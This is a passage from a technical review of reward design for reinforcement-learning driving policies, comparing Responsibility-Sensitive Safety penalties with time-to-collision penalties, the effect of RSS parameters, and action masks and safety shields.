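The safe-distance rule brings a formal safety model into the reward. In simplified form, its robustness is the actual gap minus the required one. With a required gap of 56.5 metres, a gap of 40 metres scores −16.5, a gap of 60 scores 3.5, and a gap of 100 scores 43.5. Unless the designer caps the value, the car keeps gaining points by dropping further back. The PALCAS penalty avoids this because it is zero at any safe gap.

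The researchers wanted the car to predict violations that a planner would detect too late. A planner with a two-second horizon can't react to a violation 2.1 seconds away. For example, a car could be overtaking a long truck as both approach a no-overtaking sign. Every two-second plan may be legal at first, but by the time the sign comes within the planner's horizon, the car has no room to return to the right-hand lane.

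To deal with this, they trained a critic to predict the robustness the car would accumulate in future, so a state can get a low value well before the violation. They used an existing motion planner instead of a policy network. The planner generates candidate trajectories and chooses among them by cost, and they added the critic's predictions to that cost, alongside comfort and reaching the goal.

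Training used 100 scenarios from highD, a set of recordings of German motorway traffic, and ran for 20,000 steps for each rule. For the safe-distance rule, the critic's predictions explained about 90 per cent of the variation in returns. The critic reacted to the no-overtaking sign from about 70 metres away. At 30 metres per second, the car covers that distance in 2.3 seconds, so the critic gives only slightly more warning than a two-second planning horizon.

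The evidence consists of training curves and maps of the critic's predictions. The paper reports no violation or collision rates, so it shows that a critic can learn to anticipate a broken rule but not that the car breaks fewer rules. Giving a policy information about the rules may not be enough to make it follow them. In ship simulations, *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024) found that trained policies with information about the traffic rules still broke them frequently and collided.

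### RSS in rewards that search for failures

RSS can also be used in a reward to identify who caused a collision. Time-to-collision can't do this, since it is equally short for both road users. Corso and colleagues therefore used RSS in the reward for their program that searches for collisions.

The program controls the movements of a pedestrian at a crossing and adds errors to the car's sensor readings. It loses many points if it fails to cause a collision and a few for each unlikely action, so it learns to find the most probable crashes. With the original reward, most of these crashes were useless to engineers. In one, the pedestrian walked into the side of a passing car.

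Corso and colleagues changed the reward so that a collision counted only if the car had responded improperly under RSS for more than a set share of the time. They sampled 1,000 attempts from a program trained on each reward. The car was usually not at fault with the original reward, but with the new one it had behaved improperly at some point before every collision, and in most cases for more than a quarter of the simulation. In one example, sensor errors caused the car to drive on when a pedestrian stepped out in front of it.

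When the program fails to cause a qualifying collision, the published formula deducts 10,000 points, plus up to 1,000 more as the share of improper behaviour rises. This penalises the program for provoking bad driving, which is the opposite of the stated aim. The formula may contain a misprint, or the stricter definition of a collision may have been enough on its own to produce the results.

*Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) also uses RSS to search for dangerous situations. Its reward includes the safe following distance as one of several metrics, but not the sideways distance.

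## How do the two kinds of reward judge the same manoeuvre, and what does the safety model cost?

A time-to-collision (TTC) penalty and an RSS penalty can give opposite results for the same scene. In the three cases below, the case-based reward subtracts points when TTC is under 4 seconds, and the safety-model reward subtracts points when the gap is shorter than the RSS distance. As in the earlier example, the RSS distance is calculated with a response time of 1 second, acceleration of up to 2 m/s² during that time, then braking at 4 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 8 m/s² for the car ahead.

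| Scene | TTC | TTC penalty | RSS distance | RSS penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following 15 m behind a car, both at 20 m/s | Infinite | No | 56.5 m | Yes |
| Approaching a parked car at 6 m/s, 20 m away | 3.3 s | Yes | 15 m | No |
| Another car cuts in 20 m ahead, both at 20 m/s | Infinite | No | 56.5 m | Yes for the gap, but not necessarily for the ego's response |

### Following at matched speed

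Suppose the car ahead brakes at 8 metres per second squared. An ego vehicle that responds after 1 second and then brakes just as hard needs a gap of 20 metres. If the gap is only 15 metres, it hits the car ahead at a relative speed of 8 metres per second. The TTC penalty is zero until the car ahead starts to brake, so a policy can learn to keep a larger gap only if cars in the simulator brake hard often enough to cause crashes.

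*Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) gives an extreme example. A car drives at 10 metres per second behind one driving at 9.99. An emergency braking system that acts when TTC falls below 2 seconds would do nothing until the gap fell below 2 centimetres, so it would treat a gap of 3 centimetres as safe.

A designer can also catch tailgating without RSS by adding a headway penalty. The headway here is only 0.75 seconds.

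### Approaching a parked car

At 6 metres per second, the ego vehicle could stop within 9 metres by braking at a comfortable 2 metres per second squared. The TTC penalty already applies, even though the car has 20 metres in which to stop. To avoid the penalty throughout the approach, the car would have to keep its speed in metres per second below a quarter of the gap in metres. At a distance of 10 metres, this allows 2.5 metres per second, while RSS allows 4.2. RSS also requires very low speeds closer to the parked car, because it assumes that the ego might accelerate before it brakes. At 4 metres, the TTC limit is 1 metre per second and the RSS limit is 1.5.

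At high speed, RSS is the stricter of the two. A car approaching a stationary one at 30 metres per second gets the TTC penalty from 120 metres away, while RSS requires a gap of 159 metres. The two distances are equal at about 19 metres per second. A fixed TTC threshold is stricter than RSS in town and more lenient on a motorway because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. The designer could make the threshold rise with speed, but would need a reason for the shape of the curve, and the RSS formula provides one.

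### When another car cuts in

When the other car moves in 20 metres ahead, the relative-shortfall penalty used in PALCAS immediately subtracts 0.65 points from the ego car's reward, even though the ego car has done nothing wrong. If the policy can't influence how often this happens, the penalty mainly adds noise to training. If it can, the policy may learn something useful, such as slowing down near a slip road, or it may learn to block cars that want to merge.

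A reward based on the proper response depends only on what the ego does. The sideways gap became unsafe last, so the other car has to respond, as in the earlier cut-in example. The ego loses no reward as long as it stays in its lane.

If the other car comes in anyway, the ego has to restore a safe distance, provided it can do so without endangering anyone else. Braking at 2 metres per second squared achieves this in 2.6 seconds. By then the ego has slowed to 14.8 metres per second and the gap has grown to 26.8 metres, just over the 26.1 metres that RSS then requires. The ego would lose points only if it failed to attempt such a manoeuvre. The time allowed for the manoeuvre is another parameter that RSS leaves open.

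This kind of reward needs a memory because the current positions don't show which distance became unsafe last. Zhang and colleagues' penalty for not braking in a dangerous situation is a simpler version that needs no memory.

### The numbers inside the safety model

RSS replaces the TTC threshold with several parameters, and their values can also change the verdict. In the car-following case, reducing the response time to 0.3 seconds lowers the required gap from 56.5 to 34.1 metres. Raising the ego's braking rate to 6 metres per second squared instead lowers it to 36.3 metres. Both changes together lower it to 16.5 metres. If the designer also assumes that the ego doesn't accelerate while responding, the required gap is 14.3 metres, so the 15-metre gap is safe under RSS too.

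Published values differ by enough to matter. Intel's *Parameter Discussion* explains the starting values in an open-source RSS library. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) chose its values so that the result would roughly match a German rule of thumb, which sets the gap in metres at half the speed in km/h. The table applies each set to two cars driving at 20 metres per second:

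| Values | Response time (s) | Acceleration (m/s²) | Ego braking (m/s²) | Leader braking (m/s²) | Required gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked cases | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 56.5 |
| Intel, self-driving car | 1 | 3.5 | 4 | 8 | 65.8 |
| Intel, human driver | 2 | 3.5 | 4 | 8 | 113.1 |
| Abouelazm and colleagues' junction reward | 0.3 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 40.7 |
| *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* | 0.6 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 32.0 |

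Road and brake conditions can change the distance even more. In the Intel-funded study *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) calculated the required gap between two cars travelling at 25 metres per second. It was about 40 metres when both cars could brake well, 1.4 metres when an ego car with excellent brakes followed a car with poor ones, and 727 metres when an ego car on ice followed a car on a good surface.

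These parameters describe physical quantities, so an engineer can measure the ego's response time and braking on a test track. If the proposed response time is 0.3 seconds and the car takes 0.8, the proposed value is wrong. Penalty weights, such as 0.1 points for a short gap and 15 for a collision, can't be checked against a measurement, so the designer can only train a policy and see how it drives.

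But setting the values also takes judgement about how much risk to accept. Intel notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12 metres per second squared, yet its library assumes 8, a figure from German driving schools, partly because a large difference between hard and gentle braking makes a car too cautious for dense traffic. Designers of a safety-model reward must also choose a weight to convert each metre short of the safe distance into points.

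### How far human driving falls short

There is little evidence on how often people break the RSS distance itself, but studies of similar rules give a rough idea. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) applied another safe-distance rule, with a reaction time of 1 second, to recordings of dense merging traffic. Drivers were too close to the car ahead about 8 per cent of the time at the German site and 4 per cent at the Chinese one. At both sites, about one lane change in four left too little room for the car behind. Earlier work that left out the reaction time found far fewer violations, so these rates depend on the rule's parameters as well as on the drivers.

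*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) checked a safety-distance rule against 14.3 million data points from Waymo's recordings. Just over half of the drivers followed it strictly, and most of the others broke it only slightly.

A reward that enforces such a distance therefore trains the ego to drive differently from many of the people around it. In dense traffic, other drivers are likely to move into a 56.5-metre gap, and the ego has to drop back each time.

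### The effect on traffic flow

Longer gaps also mean fewer cars per lane. The Federal Highway Administration's *A Data-Driven Comparison of Car-Following Behaviors of Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) fitted a standard car-following model to recorded traffic. For small vehicles, it found a desired gap of 3.6 metres plus the distance travelled in 1.46 seconds, or about 33 metres at 20 metres per second. Automated vehicles kept almost the same time gap, 1.53 seconds.

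If every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly this gap, a lane carries about 1,900 cars an hour. With gaps of 56.5 metres, it carries about 1,170. With the faster response and stronger braking, which shorten the gap to 16.5 metres, it would carry more than 3,300. The loss of capacity therefore comes from the parameters, and using RSS doesn't necessarily cause it.

Simulations also suggest that worst-case assumptions can reduce traffic flow. *Microsimulation of Energy and Flow Effects from Optimal Automated Driving* (2019) discusses an earlier controller, not called RSS, that was designed for the hardest possible braking by the car ahead. It significantly reduced road capacity unless most cars were connected and automated, and the researchers later switched to a probabilistic limit. *A Right-of-Way Based Strategy to Implement Safe and Efficient Driving* (2019) describes the original RSS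 as too conservative for efficient traffic and proposes assigning priority among cars at junctions without traffic lights.

### Calibrating the parameters

One way to address the criticism that the safety model is too cautious is to fit its parameters to real driving. Huang, Elli and colleagues (2021) developed a method for this in *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety*. The method uses both ordinary and safety-critical driving, so it doesn't depend on a large collection of crashes. They evaluated the calibrated model on recordings from Los Angeles.

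*SafeCast* (2025) predicts the movements of other road users. It estimates their acceleration and braking limits from their recorded trajectories, partly because fixed values are too cautious. But a car's recent movements show only how hard it has braked, which may be less than its limit.

Calibration can also defeat the purpose of the model. If a designer adjusts the formula until most human drivers comply, the formula will classify tailgating that is common in the data as safe. The RSS proof will still hold under the new assumptions, but real cars will violate those assumptions more often.

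The sideways parameters show how usefulness can influence the choice of values. Suppose two cars, each 2 metres wide, drive in the middle of neighbouring 3-metre lanes, so each has half a metre to the lane line. If either might drift for 2 seconds before correcting, and the limits on sideways acceleration and braking are equal, both limits have to be below 0.1 metres per second squared for the cars to pass safely. But a lane change would then take almost 8 seconds. Intel therefore allows sideways acceleration of 0.2 metres per second squared and assumes braking of at least 0.8. At these limits, drifting for 2 seconds and then correcting takes exactly the half metre available.

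Koopman and colleagues prefer to divide driving conditions into many small regions, such as flat dry roads or hills with ice, and to give each its own limits. The car can then follow more closely on a dry road than on ice. The safety proof still applies within each region, but it becomes uncertain whether the car has identified the region correctly. In a simulator, the road conditions are known, so a reward could use the right region throughout training. On a real road, the car has to infer the region from weather reports, maps and its own sensors.

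### Extended versions of RSS

Much of the required gap comes from assuming that the ego accelerates just before it brakes. In Intel's example, two cars travel at 50 km/h and the response time is 2 seconds. The required gap is 40 metres if the ego doesn't accelerate and about 80 metres if it accelerates at 4 metres per second squared. German drivers customarily keep 25 metres. Intel suggests assuming that cars don't accelerate beyond the speed limit.

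*Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* (Hassanin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) replaces this assumed acceleration with the ego's actual acceleration in the previous time step, or zero if it was slowing down, and adds a fixed standstill gap. In the car-following case above, if the ego held a steady speed, the required distance would fall from 56.5 metres to 45 metres plus the standstill gap.

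They tested this version in 6,146 car-following scenes recorded in Shanghai, including 223 near-crashes. It gave higher average speeds, smaller gaps and more comfortable acceleration than the original RSS. In most of the near-crashes, the average minimum TTC rose from the human drivers' 1.65 seconds to 4.08 with one controller, and from 1.53 to 3.44 with another. The gains don't come from the new formula alone, because it made acceleration less stable and the researchers had to modify the controllers too.

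Intel considered a similar change for its library and rejected it. A car may speed up without the driver intending it, for example on a downhill slope, and the driver's intentions wouldn't matter if regulators made RSS distances compulsory.

Other extensions add to the ways a car can avoid a collision. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the model, describes a version that allows swerving as well as braking. In its example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 81.5 metres to stop behind a parked one. Accelerating sideways at 4 metres per second squared, it would move 2 metres across in 1 second. With the same response time, it could therefore get past in about 43 metres if the next lane is free. The introduction also suggests taking turn signals into account, since a driver who has seen one has less excuse for being surprised.

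Lin and colleagues combined their more specific rules with a new path planner and reduced motorway merging time by 73.5 per cent in simulation. Because they changed the planner too, the result doesn't measure the effect of the rules alone.

Some extensions make the car more cautious. Lin and colleagues mention one that keeps an extra gap to allow for human errors and another, RSS+, that they think could make driving too conservative. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving software that runs outside the car. Any delay in the connection adds to the response time, and in the following case each extra tenth of a second increases the required gap by 3.3 metres.

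### Pedestrians and hidden road users

For a pedestrian standing on a residential street, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume a response time of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 metres per second squared. The pedestrian could then move 50 centimetres before stopping, so the ego must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around the pedestrian. A time-to-collision (TTC) penalty doesn't apply to a pedestrian standing just outside the ego's path, because the two would never meet at their present speeds and directions.

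Hidden pedestrians are much harder to allow for. With the parameters of the worked cases, an ego that had to be able to stop for a child stepping out from behind a parked car 8 metres ahead could drive at only 3.4 metres per second, or 12 km/h, along the whole row of parked cars. Koopman and colleagues expect gridlock if a car treats every parked vehicle as certain to be hiding a child. The RSS assumption that the child won't run out avoids the gridlock, but the reward then gives the ego no incentive to slow down.

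As a compromise, Koopman and colleagues propose varying the car's caution with the evidence. The car could drive faster in the middle of the night, more slowly when children are nearby, and very slowly after a ball rolls into the road. They leave the mathematics of these changes to future work. A case-based reward could include the same distinctions, but someone would have to list the signs of danger and set a value for each.

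Motorways have a similar problem, because the car ahead may hide a stationary one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that an ego travelling at 30 metres per second would need 45 metres to stop, even if it braked immediately at 10 metres per second squared. Many drivers keep a much shorter gap, so RSS lets the ego rely on the car ahead to keep its own distance.

The experimental evidence on pedestrians is thin. In the application that Lin and colleagues mention in their survey, RSS checked only the lengthwise distance.

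### Computing, tracking and audit

A lengthwise RSS check takes only a few more arithmetic operations than TTC. RSS treats each road user separately, so the computation grows only in proportion to their number. The full model needs more computing power, because the ego may have to search for an evasive manoeuvre or, in a car park, compare sets of possible paths.

Both kinds of penalty depend on accurate positions and speeds, and neither can respond to a car that the sensors have missed. RSS also needs sideways speeds, lane positions, which car has priority, and a record of how the situation became dangerous. If the tracking software loses a car and then treats it as a new one, that record is gone. In a simulator all this information is exact, but errors matter when designers calculate rewards from recorded traffic. For example, *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* found perception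 errors in the Waymo recordings that affected the count of the most extreme violations.

The ego can't observe the most important RSS input, which is how hard the car ahead can brake. Koopman and colleagues point out that new tyres, upgraded brakes or even the strength of the driver's leg can change it. TTC doesn't need this number, but only because it assumes the car ahead won't brake.

RSS is easier to audit in one respect, because an inspector can ask for the parameters, compare them with measurements and recalculate any verdict. For example, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a required distance of roughly 15 metres for a pedestrian running at 10 km/h, but the parameters they state for that example produce only about 5 metres.

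RSS also gives an inspector far more to check than a TTC penalty, which is one division and a threshold. The 2017 paper has 26 numbered definitions, and Koopman and colleagues found a case that the basic following formula misses. If the ego brakes harder than the car ahead, the two can collide before they stop, but the formula only checks that the ego's stopping point is behind the other car's. For an ego with excellent brakes behind a car with poor ones, both travelling at 25 metres per second, the original formula requires no following distance, while the corrected version requires 1.4 metres. A designer who raises the ego's braking rate to make RSS less conservative therefore has to check that the original formula still applies.

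## Can a penalty make a learned policy safe, or must safety be enforced outside the reward?

Penalising a car for breaking RSS doesn't guarantee that it will comply. The argument that cars don't collide under RSS holds only if they respond properly every time, and a penalty only lowers the return when they don't. A policy may still respond improperly if doing so lets it make enough extra progress, if training hasn't yet corrected the mistake, or if it meets a scene unlike those it trained on. In the 2025 junction experiment, the car trained with a risk penalty still crashed in about a fifth of drives in the lightest traffic.

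Yan and colleagues call penalties and limits on average violations "soft" constraints, because a policy can violate them, especially early in training. A "hard" constraint prevents the car from carrying out an unsafe action. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues originally designed RSS as a hard constraint, a "safety seal" on a self-driving car's decisions.

### An accident with a probability of one in a million

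A year before they published RSS, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua argued in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016) that a reward can't secure safety by itself. They considered a car that is learning to overtake. Its return is −r if it has an accident, and otherwise between −1 and 1, depending on whether it completes the manoeuvre and how smoothly it drives. If accidents happen with probability p, they lower the average return by about pr.

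Suppose the probability of an accident, p, is one in a million, a completed overtake scores 1 and staying behind scores −1. If the accident penalty, r, is 10,000, accidents lower the average return by only 0.01. A reckless policy that completes one more overtake in every 100 attempts gains 0.02, so its average return is higher despite the accidents. To prevent this, r has to be much larger than 1/p, which here is a million.

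If r is 10 million, accidents lower the average by 10 points, more than any number of completed overtakes can add. But now the returns are extremely noisy. Their variance is approximately

Var(R) ≈ pr²

which is 10⁻⁶ × (10⁷)² = 10⁸. The standard deviation is therefore 10,000 points, while accident-free attempts differ by at most 2.

If each training update uses 10,000 attempts, about 99 updates in 100 contain no accident and give the algorithm no sign that reckless overtaking is dangerous. In the remaining update, a single accident lowers the average return by 1,000 points, which outweighs every other influence on that average. Measuring a policy's average return with a standard error of 1 point would take 100 million attempts.

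The usual way to reduce noise is to subtract a baseline, such as the critic's prediction in PPO. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the baseline would be just as hard to estimate. Any algorithm that learns from sampled accidents also needs a million attempts, on average, to see one.

The argument is strongest for a reward that penalises only accidents. Near misses are much more common, so a penalty for short gaps gives more frequent feedback, and developers can stage dangerous scenes in a simulator. The Gigaflow policy rarely crashed even though its collision penalty was small, but a reward with so small a penalty doesn't ensure safety when safety and progress conflict.

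*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) compares penalising contact with penalising closeness in a small simulated test with pillars as obstacles. Making the collision penalty 25 or 50 times larger widened the clearance only partially and unreliably across ten training runs for each value. A reward based on distance from the pillars produced a safety margin in every run.

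Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues divide the driving policy in two. The learned part selects a target speed, a position across the road, and whether to give way to each nearby car, go ahead of it or keep clear of it. A planner with no learned parts turns these choices into a trajectory, rejecting any that leaves the road or comes close to where another car is predicted to be at about the same time. The learned part can then optimize comfort and progress without learning about rare accidents.

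They demonstrated this design on a road where cars merge from both sides, but they used proprietary software and did not compare the design with other methods. The case for it therefore rests on the mathematics. The planner's constraints are also only as reliable as its predictions of where the other cars will go.

### When a penalty can be enough

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, defend the use of a reward alone. They calculate how low the reward for an unsafe ending must be:

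R_unsafe < min(R_min, (R_min − R_max)·D/C)

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards per step. D is the longest time, in steps, that any policy takes on average to finish. C measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. It is the smallest difference between two policies in their chance of ending safely, measured from the state where they differ most. (Pairs of equally safe policies have to be left out, since they would make C zero.)

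Suppose ordinary rewards run from 0 to 1, D is 1,000 steps and C is 1. A penalty just above 1,000 points is then enough. But if one policy is safer than another by only one in a million, C is at most a millionth, and the penalty has to exceed a billion points, an enormous penalty like the one in the rare-accident argument.

The theorem also assumes that the algorithm doesn't discount future rewards, that every drive eventually ends, and that an unsafe event ends the drive immediately. A policy counts as "safe" if it has the lowest probability of an unsafe ending that any policy can achieve, which may be well above zero. The theorem describes the best possible policy, which training may not find.

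D and C are very hard to estimate in practice, so the algorithm sets the penalty to the difference between the highest and lowest returns it has predicted so far, which amounts to assuming that C is 1. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested it on a grid with a lava square and on simulated robots that had to avoid hazards, but not on driving. They report that robots trained this way learned to avoid the hazards, while earlier methods often violated the safety limits. They also found that large penalties slowed learning.

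Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, reach a much smaller penalty by making stronger assumptions. Their algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization, learns to predict what will happen next and penalises predicted violations. One of their examples is a car that is too close to a pedestrian to stop. It hasn't hit anyone yet, but a collision is already unavoidable. If every such state leads to a violation within H steps, the penalty K for each step after the violation has to satisfy

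K > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and H is 50 steps, or 5 seconds. A reckless car can collect at most 39.5 discounted points before the crash. The crash comes within 50 steps, so discounting leaves at least 60.5 per cent of its penalty. A one-off penalty of just over 65 points therefore outweighs anything the car could gain.

The overtaking car needed millions of points, but 65 are enough here because Thomas and colleagues assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result. An unsafe action then leads to a crash every time, instead of one time in a million. Their guarantee also requires the algorithm's predictions to include the true next state, which is difficult when other drivers can do many different things.

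The practical algorithm also departs from the theorem by averaging over several predictions instead of using the worst one, because planning for the worst made it too cautious to explore. On simulated walking and running robots, it had fewer safety violations than several competing methods and earned similar rewards.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) gives a more general condition. At a single decision, a fixed penalty is enough if the agent's possible gain from a forbidden action is limited; otherwise, no fixed penalty works in every case. The car on the blocked road is an example of the unlimited case if there is no limit to the points it can lose by waiting.

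### How an RSS mask works during learning

An action mask removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. Suppose the ego vehicle is 60 metres behind another car and both are driving at 20 metres per second. With the RSS values used in the worked cases, the required gap is 56.5 metres, so the mask removes nothing and the policy can accelerate, keep speed or brake.

The policy accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. After half a second, the ego is travelling at 21 metres per second and the gap is 59.75 metres, but RSS now requires 63.1 metres. The mask removes "accelerate" and "keep speed", so the policy can only brake. After about 0.2 seconds of braking at 4 metres per second squared, the gap is safe again and the other actions return. While the gap is safe, the policy can try any action, and this is how it learns to make progress.

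The learning algorithm has to take the mask into account too. A deep Q-network learns the value of an action partly from the value of the best action in the next state. If that calculation includes actions the mask will remove, the network overestimates the value of states where a forbidden action has the highest estimated value. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) therefore restricts the update to permitted actions. In the paper's simulated motorway tests, this method performed better than both a weighted reward and constrained training, according to Yan and colleagues.

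Lin and colleagues mention an earlier system that applied an RSS mask in both training and testing. Keeping the mask in testing matters because a policy that has always trained with it may never have experienced a collision or learned to avoid one.

### Other ways to enforce safety

A safety program can also change an action after the policy has chosen it. In **action replacement**, the program substitutes an action known to be safe, such as braking in Zhang and colleagues' junction system. In **action projection**, it substitutes the safe action nearest to the policy's choice. If the policy chooses an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared and the highest safe value is 0.4, the car accelerates at 0.4.

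Projection can make learning harder. Requests for 1 and 3 metres per second squared both become 0.4 and earn the same reward, so the policy can't learn which was worse. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) adds a penalty for unsafe requests so that the safety program steps in less often. The best size of penalty varied between tasks, so the designer may still have a weight to tune even with a safety program in place. A simulated drone needed a large penalty, while a small one worked best in a navigation task where an obstacle always lay between the start and the goal.

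**Constrained training** stays closer to an ordinary reward. The designer sets a limit on average violations, such as one unsafe gap per 100 drives, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty weight λ to meet it:

maximise: return − λ(violations − limit)

The penalty weight, λ, rises while the car's average number of violations is above the limit and falls once it is below, so the designer doesn't have to guess the weight. But because the limit applies to the average, a car that commits one violation in 100 drives still meets a limit of 0.01 violations per drive. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) therefore adds a check that simulates each chosen action, compares the result with the predicted paths of nearby cars, and corrects the action if it's unsafe.

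A **filter on finished plans** checks several whole trajectories from the planner and discards those that fail. The car drives the best of the rest. If none passes, the car needs a fallback such as braking. RSS can also trigger that fallback directly. In one of the comparison systems in *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the car brakes as soon as the gap is no longer than the RSS distance.

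All these checks depend on a model of the surroundings. *RECREG* (2026) points out that classical safety checks provide strong guarantees because engineers build them from a formal model of the environment, which reinforcement learning normally lacks. RSS supplies part of such a model, so a mask based on RSS depends on the same assumptions as the RSS proof.

### An early mask at a junction

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura trained a policy at Honda to turn at a junction without traffic signs. The policy could wait or set off at one of three accelerations. A separate program predicted where other cars would be if they kept their speed, surrounded each one with a margin that grew over time, and removed any action that would bring the ego car into a margin. If no action was left, the car waited.

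The policy had no collisions in 20,000 simulated training runs, even though its reward had no collision penalty, because the mask prevented them. The reward instead encouraged courtesy to other drivers. One version depended on how far the ego vehicle stayed from other cars, and another gave 1 point for getting through and subtracted 0.1 for every time step in which another driver had to brake. Policies learned with the distance reward did much better than a fixed rule with a wider margin, so that reward also improved on the mask.

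The guarantee behind the mask is weak, however. In the paper's example, the margin is 7.6 times the standard deviation of the random error in a car's predicted position. The formula then limits the probability that the car leaves its margin to

1/(2 × 7.6²) ≈ 0.9 per cent

Lowering this limit to one in a million would require a margin of about 707 standard deviations, or 2.1 kilometres with the example's standard deviation of 3 metres. The true probability is probably far lower than the limit, but the proof doesn't show that. The proof also assumes that other drivers aren't trying to cause a crash. Isele and colleagues add that the mask also removes some safe actions, so the finished policy may not be the best possible.

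### Comparing a check with a penalty

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares using only a penalty with adding a mask that removes risky moves. The test is a simple grid world where an agent gains 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 1 for slipping into lava. The agent had few accidents during training when the mask was on. With only the penalty, it earned a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava until training ended. The paper doesn't report results for a larger penalty, which might have narrowed the gap.

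*Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (Yin, Kasmi and Farhi, 2026) offers a closer comparison for driving. They trained a connected car to join the back of a platoon, a group of automated cars driving close together in the next lane. One version of the reward subtracted 100 points for joining with a time-to-collision below 2 seconds, and 50 points for letting it fall below 1 second in the original lane. The other version removed these penalties and used the same thresholds to block the trained policy's actions.

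The table covers the four traffic settings in which the platoon lane was busiest. DDQN is a variant of the deep Q-network (DQN) that is less prone to overestimating returns.

| Algorithm | Success with penalty (%) | Success with check (%) | Collisions with check (%) | Attempts abandoned with check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Over 97.5 | 94.4–96.9 | 0.0–0.1 | 2.8–5.2 |
| DQN | Under 90 | 91.6–93.7 | 0.0 | 6.1–8.3 |
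| DDQN | Under 90 | 95.5–97.1 | 0.0 | 2.8–4.3 |

With the penalty, PPO collided in up to 1 per cent of attempts. The check almost eliminated these collisions, but the car gave up on more attempts, including some that would have succeeded with a small margin. For the other two algorithms, the check also raised the success rate, because the penalty had led to many failed attempts.

Both versions kept a 10,000-point collision penalty, so neither relied on the check alone. At one collision per 100 attempts, the penalty subtracts an average of 100 points per attempt, as much as a success adds, but at one per million it would subtract only 0.01. The check used time-to-collision rather than RSS.

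Safety checks can also speed up learning. In *Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changing using Decentralised Safety Shields* (2025), policies in light traffic reached high rewards after 13,200 training episodes with a check and 19,800 without one. The largest effect on safety in driving was in Yan and colleagues' motorway system, which crashed in most drives without the component that blocks unsafe actions.

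None of these experiments compares an RSS mask with an RSS penalty. Comparisons between masks are also scarce. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that many masks used in driving research are fixed rules that do not depend on the car's current state.

### When the policy already drives well

A safety check may add less to a better policy. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PlanRL*, trained a policy with a reward much like that of Roach, the 2021 CARLA policy. Roach controls the steering and pedals directly. PlanRL's policy chooses an acceleration and a sideways position, and a planner turns them into a one-second trajectory that the car can physically follow. The researchers tested both policies with and without an emergency-brake rule from an earlier system. These are the averages over 76 CARLA routes:

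| Policy | Success (%) | Route completion (%) | Driving score | Vehicle collisions per km | Times stuck per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roach | 59 | 96 | 75 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Roach with brake rule | 68 | 95 | 79 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| PlanRL | 67 | 99 | 80 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| PlanRL with brake rule | 70 | 93 | 81 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

The rule raised Roach's success rate by 9 percentage points and PlanRL's by 3. In dense traffic in one CARLA town, the gains were 15 and 3 points. Lim and colleagues conclude that their policy already brakes well enough without the rule, and blame the lower route completion on overcautious braking.

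The collision rates don't support the first conclusion. The rule cut PlanRL's collisions with other vehicles by more than half, as it did for Roach. PlanRL's success rate rose less because the car got stuck about six times as often. The rule made both policies safer, but it reduced PlanRL's progress more. A policy trained with the rule might learn to avoid getting stuck, but the experiment doesn't test this.

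### How companies divide the work

Waymo and PlusAI both describe a separate safety layer that checks the learned system's plans. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this design "non-negotiable". In Waymo's design, an independent program in the car checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a plan breaks a limit or risks a collision. But this program also uses AI techniques such as reinforcement learning, so it isn't a formal safety model like RSS, although some of its limits are fixed.

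PlusAI trains its self-driving truck system partly by self-play. According to the company's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, even the smartest learning system "isn't a safety case on its own". The planner proposes several trajectories, a layer called Guardrails screens them with collision checks and other basic constraints, and the truck follows the best one that passes.

Mobileye has said less about how it combines the two. Its job advertisement for a *Reinforcement Learning Researcher* describes reinforcement learning as a complement to classical planning in complex, interactive traffic, and lists reward design among the duties. The advertisement doesn't mention RSS or a safety layer, although Mobileye presents RSS elsewhere as part of its self-driving system.

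These descriptions come from the companies themselves, and none includes how often the safety layer rejects a plan or how many collisions it prevents.
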